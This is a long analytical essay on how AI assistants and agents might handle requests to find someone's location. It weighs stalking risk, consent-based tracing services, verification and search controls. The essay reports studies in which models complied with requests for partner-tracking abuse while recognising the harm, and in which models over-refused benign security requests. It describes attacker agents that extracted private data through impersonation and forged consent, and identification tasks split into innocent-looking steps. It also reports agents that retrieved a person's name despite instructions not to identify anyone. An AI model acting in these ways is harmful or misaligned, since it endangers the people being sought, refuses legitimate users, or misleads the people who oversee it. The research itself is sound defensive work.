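Poor English is evidence of where someone grew up or went to school, and has almost nothing to do with whether they are dangerous. An assistant that treats clumsy or abrupt messages as suspicious would more often refuse refugees and migrants, who have more reason than most people to look for lost relatives, and it would not stop a stalker who writes well.

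Similarly, a builder whose client disappeared without paying has every right to be furious, and swearing about the money doesn't distinguish him from other unpaid builders. He does stand out if he threatens to make the client sorry or shows an interest in where her children go to school.

Models can also misjudge a user's intent because of the words in a request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems. Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of equivalent requests without them. Explicit authorisation didn't remove the effect. A similar habit would be cruel in a location request, because a woman who has fled an abuser is likely to write "stalker" and "restraining order" herself. When a request mentions a restraining order, the assistant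 has to notice whom it protects.

The requester's sex is a weak signal of danger, even though most people picture a man looking for a woman. Suppose that men send 80 per cent of dangerous requests and half of harmless ones, and that 100 in 10,000 requests are dangerous. Knowing that the requester is a man then raises the chance of danger from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. A policy that treated men as suspect would burden 4,950 harmless men and miss 20 dangerous women. Nationality, dialect and the sound of a name are probably worse signals, since nobody has shown that they distinguish dangerous requesters from harmless ones at all.

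### How well models judge context

Experiments on intimate relationships are the closest evidence on whether models use the right signals, though none of those described here used location requests. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six AI systems in December 2025 to write messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking someone without consent. Four systems refused fewer than 1 per cent of 1,600 prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.6 per cent.

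The researchers then tested 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for the victim's relationship to the user. When the victim was "my wife" or another intimate partner instead of a stranger or acquaintance, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. The team had favoured prompts that had already produced failures, so these ratios don't describe ordinary use. They still show that two of the more cautious systems were less cautious with intimate partners, a group that includes many stalkers. Claude also failed most often on tracking and monitoring, complying with 9.25 per cent of those prompts, compared with less than 2 per cent for each other kind of abuse.

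The prompts also varied in how strongly the victim had resisted. Claude complied 29 times when the victim had shown only implicit discomfort, but only once when she had taken defensive action, such as blocking the user, reporting him or seeking legal advice. ChatGPT's compliance rate fell less, from 20.5 to 9 per cent. Blocked contact is one of the best warning signs a conversation can contain, and ChatGPT took only partial account of it.

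In a second experiment, a woman asks for help apologising to her partner for refusing to let him track her phone. In *Same violence, different answer*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) sent this request to seven systems in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the apology. The other five wrote it in 30 per cent of their replies in English, 64 per cent in Hindi and 80 per cent in Chinese. If location requests follow the same pattern, Helen Marsh's safety could depend on the language her former partner types in.

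Many of the systems identified the problem and complied anyway. Of the letters the five systems wrote, 67 per cent came in replies that also called the partner's behaviour controlling, manipulative or something similar. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) calls a related failure "aware but agreeable". In one example, a model noted that a widow had stopped taking her blood pressure medicine and intended to die, then gave her an enabling reply. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will act on a warning sign it recognises.

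The refusal rate also varied with the partner's excuse. The five systems declined to write the apology in 67 per cent of cases when he said he wanted to keep the woman safe, compared with 45 per cent both when he spoke only of love and when he said a former girlfriend had cheated on him. The systems seem to have treated protection as a common excuse for control but accepted the claim of past injury. This matters for location requests because many stalkers present themselves as the injured party. The comparison is imperfect because the user in this experiment is the person being controlled.

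A long conversation can make the problem worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed a real conflict with an AI model for eight rounds. When the model was sycophantic, flattering them and taking their side, they became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If an assistant has spent an hour agreeing that Helen Marsh treated a man unfairly, it has encouraged him and filled the conversation with its own statements in his favour, which are not evidence about her.

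Models can also lose track of an earlier warning sign. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle images and text, describes several models that refused an unsafe request but later gave detailed guidance when the user rephrased it as questions that looked innocent on their own. It proposes that models keep an estimate of risk and update it throughout the conversation.

There is some evidence that a kind purpose alone doesn't make models much more likely to comply. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote requests so that the aim was to improve a document rather than to mislead people. The refusal rate across eight models fell only from 44.2 to 41 per cent, which could be chance. But the models still recognised at least 94 per cent of the rewritten requests as misconduct. A request for Helen Marsh's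 address contains no such clear sign of misconduct, so the stated purpose may matter more.

Telling a model what to look for can help. When Lyu and colleagues added a preamble to their abusive prompts saying that the request would be assessed under the EU's directive on violence against women, all six systems refused almost everything. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many the preamble would have blocked. Correcting a system after it had answered worked only within that conversation. Claude's replies acknowledged the harm every time, but when the researchers repeated the 54 prompts it had failed in new conversations a week later, it complied with all of them again.

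*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested both kinds of error. Half of its 110 prompts came from people trying to manipulate someone, and half from people who suspected they were being manipulated. A filter designed for relationships refused the manipulators 33.6 percentage points more often than a general safety instruction did, and gave protective help to the suspected victims 39.1 points more often. The result is encouraging but biased in the filter's favor, because the filter used an AI judge's scores to choose which answers to block, and the study used the same scores to measure success. The underlying model was also small, and many of the manipulators stated their aims more openly than a careful stalker would.

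A company might instead use a second model to judge each request against its written policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such judges. Explaining unfamiliar slang improved their verdicts, but they seldom changed a verdict to follow a safety policy that differed from what they had learned in training. A developer whose policy counts workplaces as sensitive locations therefore needs to check that the judge applies that rule, because it may still treat workplaces as harmless.

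### When to ask a question

Asking the requester a question about an ambiguous message helps when the answer changes what the assistant should do and a lie wouldn't gain the requester anything dangerous. "Do you need her address, or would it be enough to get a message to her?" is a good question because many people ask for an address out of habit. "How old is your daughter?" is also a good question if the assistant would suggest different organisations for a missing child and an estranged adult but wouldn't disclose a location in either case.

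A question does harm when it reveals what someone must say to get an address. If the assistant says that it can give addresses only to relatives, the requester may falsely claim to be one. A requester who gives the wrong answer can also start a new conversation and give a better one.

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) reports this kind of adaptation among AI agents. One agent held private information about a second, and a third tried to extract it. The researchers used language models to improve the third agent's tactics, then the first agent's defences, and repeated the cycle. They scored each stage from 0 per cent, if the first agent leaked nothing, to 100 per cent, if it leaked everything in its first action. The score began at 3.4 per cent and reached 76 per cent once the third agent had adapted. New defences cut it to 2.5 per cent, but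 a further round of attacks raised it to 42.2 per cent, and a final round of defences lowered it to 7.1 per cent.

The attackers learned to impersonate people and to forge the consent of the person concerned. The best defences checked identity strictly at each step, which an assistant talking to a stranger usually can't do. Human requesters won't run hundreds of simulations, but they can tell each other online which stories work.

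Before asking the requester a question, the assistant can consider whether its next step would still be acceptable if the answer were false. If the requester says he was at university with the person, offering to help him write to the alumni office passes this test, because the office can decide whether to forward the letter, but giving him the person's home address fails it.

Open questions are usually better than leading ones. "How did you lose touch?" reveals less about the assistant's concern than "Has she blocked you?", and some people will mention a warning sign without realising it matters. In the calculation, suppose asking raises the proportion of dangerous requesters who reveal a sign from 30 to 50 per cent, and of harmless ones from 1 to 2 per cent. The chance of danger when no sign appears falls from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent, still five times the threshold for a home address. An answer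 can give the assistant a reason to be more careful, but a smooth answer isn't enough to justify giving out an address. Each question also burdens harmless people, some of whom will have to explain a bereavement or an adoption to a machine.

A question meant only to identify the right person can disclose too much. If the assistant asks a woman's former partner, "Do you mean the Helen Marsh who teaches piano in Leeds, or the nurse in York?", it gives him two cities and two occupations before he has explained anything. The assistant should ask him for details that would distinguish her, without describing the candidates.

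## Choosing a response

An assistant has options besides answering or refusing a request. The table lists them from most to least restrictive, and one reply can combine several.

| Response | What it prevents | What it costs an honest requester | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Any help from the assistant | The requester gets nothing and may give up | A determined requester tries another tool |
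| Explain lawful routes in general | A search for a particular person | Weeks of work | The explanation becomes a guide to finding people |
| Give only professional or official contact details | Disclosure of a home | No use if the person is retired or has no public job | A stalker waits outside the workplace |
| Help write a message | Disclosure of any location | The requester still needs a way to send it | The assistant polishes unwanted contact |
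| Refer to an intermediary | Disclosure without the person's agreement | Waiting, fees and eligibility rules | The service rejects the case or can't find the person |
| Disclose after verification | Disclosure to anyone who fails the check | Paperwork and loss of privacy | A dangerous requester passes |
| Disclose freely | Nothing | Nothing | Every dangerous requester gets the address |

A bare refusal tends to stop the people least likely to do harm. If an assistant refuses both Helen Marsh's old friend and her former partner, the friend, who only wanted to send a card, may drop the idea, while the former partner is likely to try elsewhere.

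General advice works best when it directs the user to someone who can make a decision. A creditor who can't find a debtor can often ask the court for permission to serve the claim another way, such as by email. A woman worried about her brother can ask the police to check on him, and they can tell her he is safe without telling her where he is.

Professional contact details are safer to share when they let someone send a message rather than show up in person. For the friend, the office email address of Helen's music school is enough. Helping to write the message is usually harmless, but if a man says that Helen has blocked him, the assistant should decline to write a more persuasive letter, because she has shown that she doesn't want to hear from him.

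### Is refusal pointless if the address is on sale?

A people-search profile can cost less than a dollar, so whether an assistant protects someone by withholding their address depends on who that person is. If Helen has owned the same house for ten years, her former partner can buy her address almost as quickly as he can ask for it. If she moved last month and the profiles still list her old flat in Leicester, he needs somebody to piece together newer traces, and an assistant that helped find her would be doing that for him.

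Small obstacles can also achieve more than seems likely. In 1998 Britain limited how many paracetamol tablets a shop could sell in one pack. Anyone could get round the limit by visiting a second shop, yet a team led by the psychiatrist Keith Hawton estimated that over the next 11 years, deaths from paracetamol overdoses in England and Wales were 43 per cent lower than expected from earlier trends. The comparison with locating people is only suggestive, because many overdoses are impulsive, while stalking can go on for years. Liam Youens reordered a failed search and waited weeks to get Amy Boyer's workplace. But delaying even someone that persistent gives their target more time to move or apply for a protection order. Buying a profile also leaves a payment record that the police can follow.

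An assistant can undo its refusal to locate someone by naming companies that sell addresses. In Sherman's test, Gemini did this right after refusing, whereas ChatGPT listed ten such companies only when he asked for them. He considers having to ask a small but real obstacle. Naming the companies leaves the requester little to do except type in a name, so it is much closer to disclosing the address than to giving general advice.

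A workable rule is to recommend routes where someone checks the request or lets the person sought decide whether to respond, and to leave out those open to anyone who pays. Assistants should make an exception for people who want to remove their own listings, because they need to know which sites to contact.

### How consent-based contact works

In consent-based contact, an intermediary finds the person sought, tells them that someone is looking and lets them decide what the requester learns. The intermediary may see the address, but the requester doesn't. Charities, courts and public registers already do this, mostly for families.

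The Salvation Army has traced relatives in Britain since 1885. Its *Family Tracing Application* (2026) requires a requester to explain in writing how they lost contact and why they want to find the relative. If the charity accepts the case, the requester pays £45, or £25 if they receive a state pension or benefits. According to the Salvation Army's *What we do*, the charity often makes first contact by letter, promising not to pass on personal information without consent. The relative learns who is looking for them and can choose direct contact, letters through the service or no contact. A search takes from a few days to more than a year.

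The charity won't investigate in secret and insists on being free to tell the person sought who is asking and why, which should deter requesters who want to go unnoticed. It also turns away people looking for friends, heirs, anyone under 18 or relatives separated by adoption, and it normally looks for a former spouse only if young children are involved. These rules exclude many former partners, but also Helen's old friend.

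Missing People, another British charity, screens requesters more closely. Its *Criteria to apply for our UK family tracing service* requires them to be blood relatives who have been out of touch for at least a year and are willing to discuss why the contact ended. *How we trace and find your family member* explains that LexisNexis, a data company, and other partners look for the relative in their records and forward the charity's letter. The charity sends at most two letters so the relative doesn't feel harassed. Someone who doesn't want contact can still send a message back. People-search companies could forward letters the same way instead of selling addresses.

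The Red Cross looks for people separated from their families by war, disaster or migration. British Red Cross' *International Family Tracing Service information sheet* describes an interview and a form, which staff send abroad for overseas searches. Under guidance from IFRC, the international federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, staff who find someone should ask that person whether the requester may know where they are and what has happened to them, and must respect the answer. The service is free and, according to ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, doesn't search for friends.

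The Red Cross receives far more requests than it can resolve. In 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and its partners registered 178,329 new requests, established what had happened to 28,693 people and ended the year with 409,855 open cases, according to the ICRC's *The human cost of not knowing*. Family reunions that year involved 796 people, according to the ICRC's *Humanity in Action 2025* (2026). War and closed borders explain much of this gap, so the figures are weak evidence of how well an intermediary could help someone reach an old friend in Leeds.

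The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *Restoring Family Links* warns Red Cross staff that traffickers are sometimes the victim's own relatives, so staff should consider that relationship before they start tracing. It also acknowledges that staff cannot get informed consent from someone they have not yet found. Consent-based contact therefore protects people from disclosure but not from being searched for, and the intermediary must be trustworthy enough to hold the address.

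Adoption registers also avoid the search. *The Adoption Contact Register* explains that Britain's official register links two people only if both have signed up, and that either can record a wish not to be contacted. Oxfordshire County Council's *Adoption Contact Register* adds that both people are told of a match, but only the adopted person receives a name and address, so any first contact has to come from them. Even when an adopted person has recorded a wish not to be contacted, the General Register Office's *Guidance notes for an adopted person to apply for entry* warns that an agency helping a birth relative may still approach them to check that their wishes haven't changed.

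Some American states let a court appoint a confidential intermediary to search for a relative separated by adoption. Under Illinois law, as amended by Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0069*, the requester pays nothing. The intermediary first checks whether the relative has already refused to share information, and a refusal less than five years old ends the search. Otherwise the intermediary can use birth and adoption records that are closed to the requester. A relative who is found has four choices:

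- reject some or all of the requests
- fill in a medical questionnaire and do nothing more
- communicate without revealing their identity
- agree to contact, which requires written consent from both sides

An intermediary who improperly reveals the relative's identity is liable for damages and can be fined up to $2,000 for each disclosure. Illinois also requires a ten-year wait before a second search for a birth parent and a court order for any search after that.

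Michigan's system is similar until the search fails. According to Michigan Courts' *Confidential Intermediaries*, if the intermediary hasn't reached the relative within six months, an adopted adult can ask the court for the birth parents' names and current addresses. A judge may release them after a hearing if the search was diligent and there is good cause. An assistant shouldn't copy this rule, because people in hiding are among the least likely to answer a letter, and the assistant has no judge to decide whether someone didn't reply out of fear.

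Neither the Salvation Army nor the Red Cross will look for an old friend, so an assistant that refers everybody to a tracing charity will send many people to a service that turns them away. It would do better to suggest that they ask a former school, an employer or a mutual acquaintance to forward a note.

### Verifying a permitted purpose

Some requesters can't rely on consent. A debtor is unlikely to agree to be found, and asking may give him time to disappear. American law deals with such cases by opening certain records only to people with a permitted purpose, meaning a reason for access listed in the statute.

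The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports used to judge whether someone should get a loan, a job, insurance or a tenancy. A company that sells these reports must make new customers identify themselves, state their purpose and promise not to use the report for anything else. It must also make a reasonable effort to check what they say. Collecting a debt can be a permitted purpose, but looking for a lost friend is not.

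The Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which followed the murder of Rebecca Schaeffer, limits the release of motor vehicle records to 14 uses, including serving court papers. A licensed private investigator can get an address, but only for one of the listed uses. Companies that resell the records must keep a record of each buyer and purpose for five years.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 restricts what financial companies, and those that receive data from them, may do with customers' private information. It matters for locating people because brokers can obtain the name, current and past addresses and Social Security number at the top of a person's credit file for uses such as preventing fraud. The Act also makes it a crime to trick a bank into revealing a customer's information.

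Brokers that sell this restricted data to law firms, insurers and investigators usually ask for proof that the customer's business exists, and some inspect its premises. Once a customer has an account, its employees typically pick a permitted purpose from a menu before each search. The broker is again relying on the requester's word, although the stated purpose is now on record and lying about it may be a crime.

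Criminals have got through such checks by inventing a business. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to people posing as legitimate companies. The Federal Trade Commission said the records concerned more than 163,000 people. It also said ChoicePoint had missed obvious signs of fraud, such as applicants who gave rented mailboxes as business addresses and used fax machines in public shops to send applications for supposedly separate firms. ChoicePoint paid $10 million in penalties and $5 million to compensate victims. It also had to start visiting some customers' premises and auditing how they used the data.

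Checking credentials does not prevent misuse by people whose credentials are real. Cory Hutcheson, a Missouri sheriff, used a service run by the prison telephone company Securus to locate people's mobile phones between 2014 and 2017. The service required a document showing legal authority for each search. Hutcheson uploaded irrelevant papers, including parts of insurance policies, and received the locations anyway. His targets included a judge and state police officers.

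A verified account could suit a law firm that serves court papers every week and would lose its licence for abusing the data, but it is a poor fit for members of the public. Helen's former husband can provide documents proving who he is, that he was married to her and perhaps that she owes him money, but none of them would show that she is afraid of him.

Imossi's *ABI UK GDPR Code of Conduct for Investigative & Litigation Support Services* requires British investigators to have a permitted purpose for finding someone and, in some cases, that person's consent before telling the client where they are. An investigator hired to find an estranged adult child may search, but must ask the child's permission before sharing any contact details. Friends, former colleagues and heirs generally get similar protection. For a debtor, the investigator may report the address without consent, after weighing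 the client's interest against the debtor's. Curiosity about a former partner is unlikely to justify even the search. Britain's data protection regulator approved the code in October 2024, according to the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row.

The code fits location requests better than the American lists do, because it doesn't treat a good reason for searching as a good reason for disclosing where the person is. Its weak point is the exception for debts and legal claims, because a controlling former husband may have a genuine claim and the investigator has to notice what else he wants.

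### Identity checks, delays, limits and notice

An AI company could also add its own obstacles to these searches. The most familiar is an identity check, which would deter people who fear being traced afterwards. It would not have deterred Youens, who gave Docusearch his real name, address and card details.

Identity checks also reduce the requester's privacy. The company would hold a list of who is looking for whom, which hackers could steal or a court could order the company to hand over. A woman who wants to know whether her abuser has moved near her would have to put her own name on that list. The checks could also exclude refugees looking for relatives, who may have no documents to show.

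A two-day delay barely inconveniences a family historian and gives an angry man time to calm down, but it won't stop someone who is obsessed. It could also be dangerous in a medical emergency, though the emergency services are better placed than an assistant to find someone quickly.

Limiting how many people each requester can look for would hinder someone compiling a list like Vance Boelter's, but most stalkers need only one address. Illinois's restriction on repeated searches suits that problem better because it counts searches for the same birth parent. To copy it, an AI company would have to recognise when requests from different accounts, with different spellings of a name, are about the same person. The company would then hold a record of people whom others are trying to find, and a leak of that record could be as harmful as the searches.

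Notifying the person sought is the most promising response, but also the most complicated. The assistant needs a reliable way to reach Helen Marsh and may alarm another woman with the same name. If the notice comes after the disclosure, all she can do is take precautions or move. If it comes first and she can say no, the company is offering consent-based contact and needs staff to handle her reply. Notice also puts some requesters at risk. If a survivor checks on her abuser, he would learn from the notice that she is thinking about him.

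### Judging the answer instead of the requester

In August 2025 OpenAI published a training method that makes a model rely less on guessing what a user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either complied in full or refused, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave detailed figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

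The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe completions and used for GPT-5, begins with examples of three kinds of reply. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without the dangerous detail, or refuse with a brief reason and an alternative. It then practises on more requests, and a scoring system rewards each answer according to the formula

r = h × s

where s measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy and h how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. Useful alternatives count towards h even if the user doesn't get what they asked for.

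Suppose someone asks for Helen Marsh's home address (the scores here are invented). Disclosing it is very helpful (h = 1) but breaks the policy (s = 0), so the reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, and might get a reward of 0.1. A refusal that offers to help with a letter and explains how to get it forwarded might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the third response, which doesn't require deciding whether to believe the requester.

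Judging a response by what it reveals suits location requests because an assistant can recognise a home address far more reliably than a stalker. Intent still matters, but only as a reason to withhold more. Under OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, a model should refuse even general information to a user who clearly states a harmful aim.

The result depends on how the developer scores borderline answers. Suppose an answer that names people-search sites has a helpfulness score of 0.9. If its safety score under the policy is 0.5, its reward is 0.45, and the offer of help with a letter earns more. If its safety score is 0.8, its reward rises to 0.72, and the model learns to name the sites. Some answers have no fixed safety score. Giving out the phone number of Helen's school is harmless if the user is a parent who wants piano lessons but dangerous if the user is her former partner, so whoever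 scores the answer has to take the conversation into account.

OpenAI's results are good but mostly concern other kinds of request. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differed in many ways besides safety training. OpenAI also compared two otherwise matched models, using human reviewers and only requests about illegal behaviour. The reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and the other model's in 30 per cent.

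Some of the about 9,000 prompts in the automated tests asked for help locating people. Yuan and colleagues put these in a category with defamation and political manipulation that made up less than a tenth of the total, and they give no separate result for the location prompts. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a later method that keeps a firm refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, which may be the better pattern for home addresses.

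### Comparing the options for 10,000 requests

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and that 80 per cent of the people sought in the 9,900 harmless requests would welcome contact. That makes 7,920 welcome contacts and 1,980 unwelcome ones. Suppose also that the assistant can find everyone, that 90 per cent of harmless requesters and half of dangerous ones would pass a verification check, and that the warning sign from the earlier calculation appears in 30 dangerous requests and 99 harmless ones.

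| Policy | Harmless requesters who reach someone who welcomes it | Dangerous requesters who get an address | Harmless requesters who get the address of someone who doesn't want contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consent-based contact | 7,920 | 0 without the person's agreement | 0 |
| Disclose after verification | 7,128 | 50 | 1,782 |
| Disclose unless there is a warning sign | 7,841 | 70 | 1,960 |
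| Disclose freely | 7,920 | 100 | 1,980 |

On these assumptions, consent-based contact serves as many willing people as free disclosure and reveals no address without the person's agreement. It doesn't help requesters looking for someone who doesn't want to hear from them. Some of these requesters, such as creditors, have a right to proceed anyway and need a court's help.

The 80 per cent figure is a plausible guess. The Salvation Army in New Zealand told the NZ Herald that more than three-quarters of the people it finds are willing to be in contact. In Ireland, 2,174 people joined a new adoption contact register in its first months, and only 145 (under 7 per cent) asked for privacy, according to The Irish Times' *Majority of people on adoption contact register want to find birth relatives* (2022). However, people who join a contact register are likely to be keener on contact than most. Both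 figures concern families, and former colleagues or old friends may feel differently.

The assumption that everyone can be found is much less realistic. The Salvation Army's *Reuniting families* gives the British service a success rate of 89 per cent, which would reduce the 7,920 to about 7,050. The Salvation Army's *Missing Persons*, which describes its programme in the eastern United States, reports about 2,000 inquiries, 600 new cases and 350 people located in an average year. Consent-based contact would serve about 4,620 of the 7,920 if the right rate is 350 in 600, but fewer than 1,400 if it is 350 in 2,000. The charity counts people it has located, some of whom will never reply.

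A message can also do harm without revealing an address. If the intermediary finds 89 per cent of the people sought by the 100 dangerous requesters, 89 people learn that someone they may be hiding from is looking for them. A requester who is told that the person refused contact also learns that the person is alive and that the letter arrived. A staff member at the New Zealand service said that two of her hardest cases were ones where the people were found but she was not allowed to tell their families they were alive.

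There are 7,920 welcome contacts for every 100 messages from dangerous requesters, or about 79 to one. The ratio stays the same if the intermediary finds a smaller share of both groups. Consent-based contact is therefore better than refusing everyone unless one frightening message is worse than 79 missed reunions. This comparison leaves out the milder annoyance of the 1,980 people who don't want to hear from a harmless requester.

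If the intermediary turns away every request with the warning sign, the ratio of welcome contacts to dangerous messages improves to 112 to one (7,841 to 70). Earlier calculations treated a harmful disclosure as 999 times as bad as a false refusal. If one of these messages is a tenth as bad as a disclosure, it is as bad as about 100 false refusals. Consent-based contact would then be better than refusing everyone if the intermediary screens requests, and worse if it doesn't.

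## Limiting the search while it runs

An agent may already have found Helen Marsh's address before it decides how to respond. Checks on the requester's first message and the agent's final answer don't cover the many searches the agent may run and the pages it may read in between.

### How an address turns up along the way

Suppose a user asks why a music school in Leicester closed. The agent finds a newspaper report that quotes a former teacher, Helen Marsh, and searches for her name in case she has said more elsewhere. One of the results is a people-search profile that shows the agent her address. A check on the user's message would have found nothing wrong, because he never asked where anyone lives.

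Agents often collect more than a task needs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds, in which nobody was trying to steal data. No agent was fully correct and safe across all the tasks. The agents often finished a task but read records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong people. Most of the tasks used simulated company systems, so the results don't show how often an agent picks up a home address from the open web.

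Agents also identify people without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to named individuals during ordinary tasks, and did so more often when instructed to. The agent that Chen and colleagues built assembled a profile one fact at a time, and no single step looked like a search for someone's home.

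The address can then reach the requester even if the answer leaves it out. If the assistant declines to give it but lists the people-search profile among its sources, he can read it with one click. The assistant may also save a note about Helen in its long-term memory and use it in another conversation weeks later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that these agents may store information nobody authorised them to keep and expose it later.

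### AgentDoxx

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the gap between what agents find and what they disclose. It tests whether an agent can name the person behind an anonymous interview. Most location requests start with a name, but both tasks require the agent to connect scattered facts to one person.

Wen and Li began with people who had revealed their identities on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and work. They collected facts from web pages that these people had linked to, then had a language model use them to write an interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers therefore know whom each of the 822 synthetic interviews describes. They removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges could not tell a sample of the interviews from real ones, and were right 49.3 per cent of the time.

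The researchers then told models to identify each interviewee. They tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as how long it reasons and whether it can search the web. Models with web access could run up to ten searches per interview, and the software removed every result from r/IAmA. The five best configurations still named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of interviews.

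All four models that ran both with and without search did better with it. Without it, three of them still named 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees from what they had learned in training, while GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8 per cent. Some models also made confident identifications more often with search. Kimi K3 did so for 39.4 per cent of interviews, up from 12.3 per cent without it.

Kimi K3 used search both to confirm names it had already guessed and to discover new ones. When Wen and Li removed search, the model could still identify 81 per cent of the people it had guessed, but only 25 per cent of those it had discovered by searching. Any model's training data is unlikely to include the new address of a woman who moved last month, so search results matter most in her case.

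The models had more trouble finding the right page than identifying the person from it. Even the most successful configuration retrieved the interviewee's name in only 53.3 per cent of interviews. When the name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person in 91.2 per cent of cases.

The researchers also tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. An instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect, cutting average accuracy across 12 configurations from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. Results differed widely between configurations, and some of these differences appear below.

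| Configuration | Correct without the instruction | Correct with the instruction | Retrieved the person's name despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, most reasoning | 95.1% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86.0% | 13.3% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with search | 42.0% | 38.5% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

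Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved the right name more than three times as often as the more careful version of Terra, although the two would seem equally safe to anyone who read only their final answers. Across all configurations, 37 per cent of the replies that withheld a name came after the agent had retrieved it, and 58 per cent still described the person, in one case in enough detail to serve as a search query. One agent ran eight searches, two of them containing the interviewee's real name, and then returned an empty answer.

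Retrieving a name is less serious than disclosing it, because a name that never leaves the agent harms nobody. But the agent can still reveal it later, in an answer to another question, a list of sources or a saved memory. The interviewees had all chosen to publish details about themselves, so agents would probably identify fewer people who avoid publicity.

### Controls on the search and what they cost

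Some models ignored the privacy instruction almost completely, so a developer shouldn't depend on it. Anthropic's rules for agents forbid tracking people, but a written ban can't interrupt a search either. The software that runs the searches can check queries before they go out and filter pages before the model reads them, even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

Before it searches, the agent should write down the purpose of the task and the least detail that would serve it. For an invitation to play at a concert, that might be "a work email address for Helen Marsh, no street address". The software can compare later queries with this statement. The statement should be as concrete as the criteria used by Baek and colleagues, who checked whether an email disclosed a particular kind of password rather than anything sensitive. This requirement makes exploratory work harder. A family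 historian often can't say what she needs until she has found it, so she would have to keep revising the statement.

Developers can also exclude people-search sites from the search, using the state registers of data brokers as a starting list. This would inconvenience people who want to know which sites list them, but the assistant can still send them to a site's removal page without opening their profiles, which would not help someone pretending to be them. Fraud investigators and lawyers would have to use a service with its own checks. Excluding sites gives only limited protection. When Wen and Li's software blocked the forum where the interviewees had introduced themselves, the best agents still named nearly half of them from other pages.

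Masking keeps the page but hides street addresses before the model reads it. An assistant that masked every address couldn't tell anyone where a restaurant is, so the software has to separate homes from other addresses. It will sometimes hide a piano teacher's studio or an executor's office, and it will miss descriptions such as "the flat above the bakery opposite the station". In AgentDoxx, standard software that masked names, places and organisations changed 0.42 per cent of the text, and at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the sample. Removing passages selected by a small model trained on how earlier agents had found people changed 2.64 per cent of the text and cut average accuracy to 35.1 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the standard masking.

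Once the agent has found the work email address, it should stop, even if it has searches left. A cap on the number or length of searches is a poor substitute, because a short search can identify people as often as a long one. Two AgentDoxx configurations each identified about 39 per cent of the interviewees, one in an average of 13 seconds and the other in 127. Stopping early can leave a mistake uncorrected, since one more search might have shown that the address belongs to a different Helen Marsh, so the agent should be free to confirm the detail it needs but not to collect others.

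The agent should reconsider the task when the search turns from a topic to a person. In the music school example, this happens when the agent puts Helen's name into a query. Software can detect that without knowing why the agent did it. When AgentDoxx's agents searched for an interviewee's real name, they went on to identify that person more than 99 per cent of the time. The agent should then check whether the task needs facts about Helen or only her comments on the school. This check would annoy people who are vetting a builder or researching the dead, so the software should let a query through if the stated purpose already covers it.

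A search can also consist of steps that each look innocent. In a separate study of 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li divided the work so that no step mentioned identifying anyone, and still found 27 probable identities, compared with 42 when they asked openly. The assistant should therefore treat linked requests as one, even when they are made on different days. This has two drawbacks: the company has to keep earlier requests to connect them with later ones, and it may wrongly link requests from different people who share an account, such as a family or a law firm.

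When the task is over, the agent should delete what it has gathered about the person sought. Models often bring up stored facts where they don't belong. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for this in long-term memory, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports the benchmark's median failure rate for leaks between unrelated contexts as 53 per cent. Those tests concern memories about the user, but a saved fact about Helen could resurface in the same way. Deletion means a genealogist has to repeat work, and it may destroy evidence Helen would later want the police to have.

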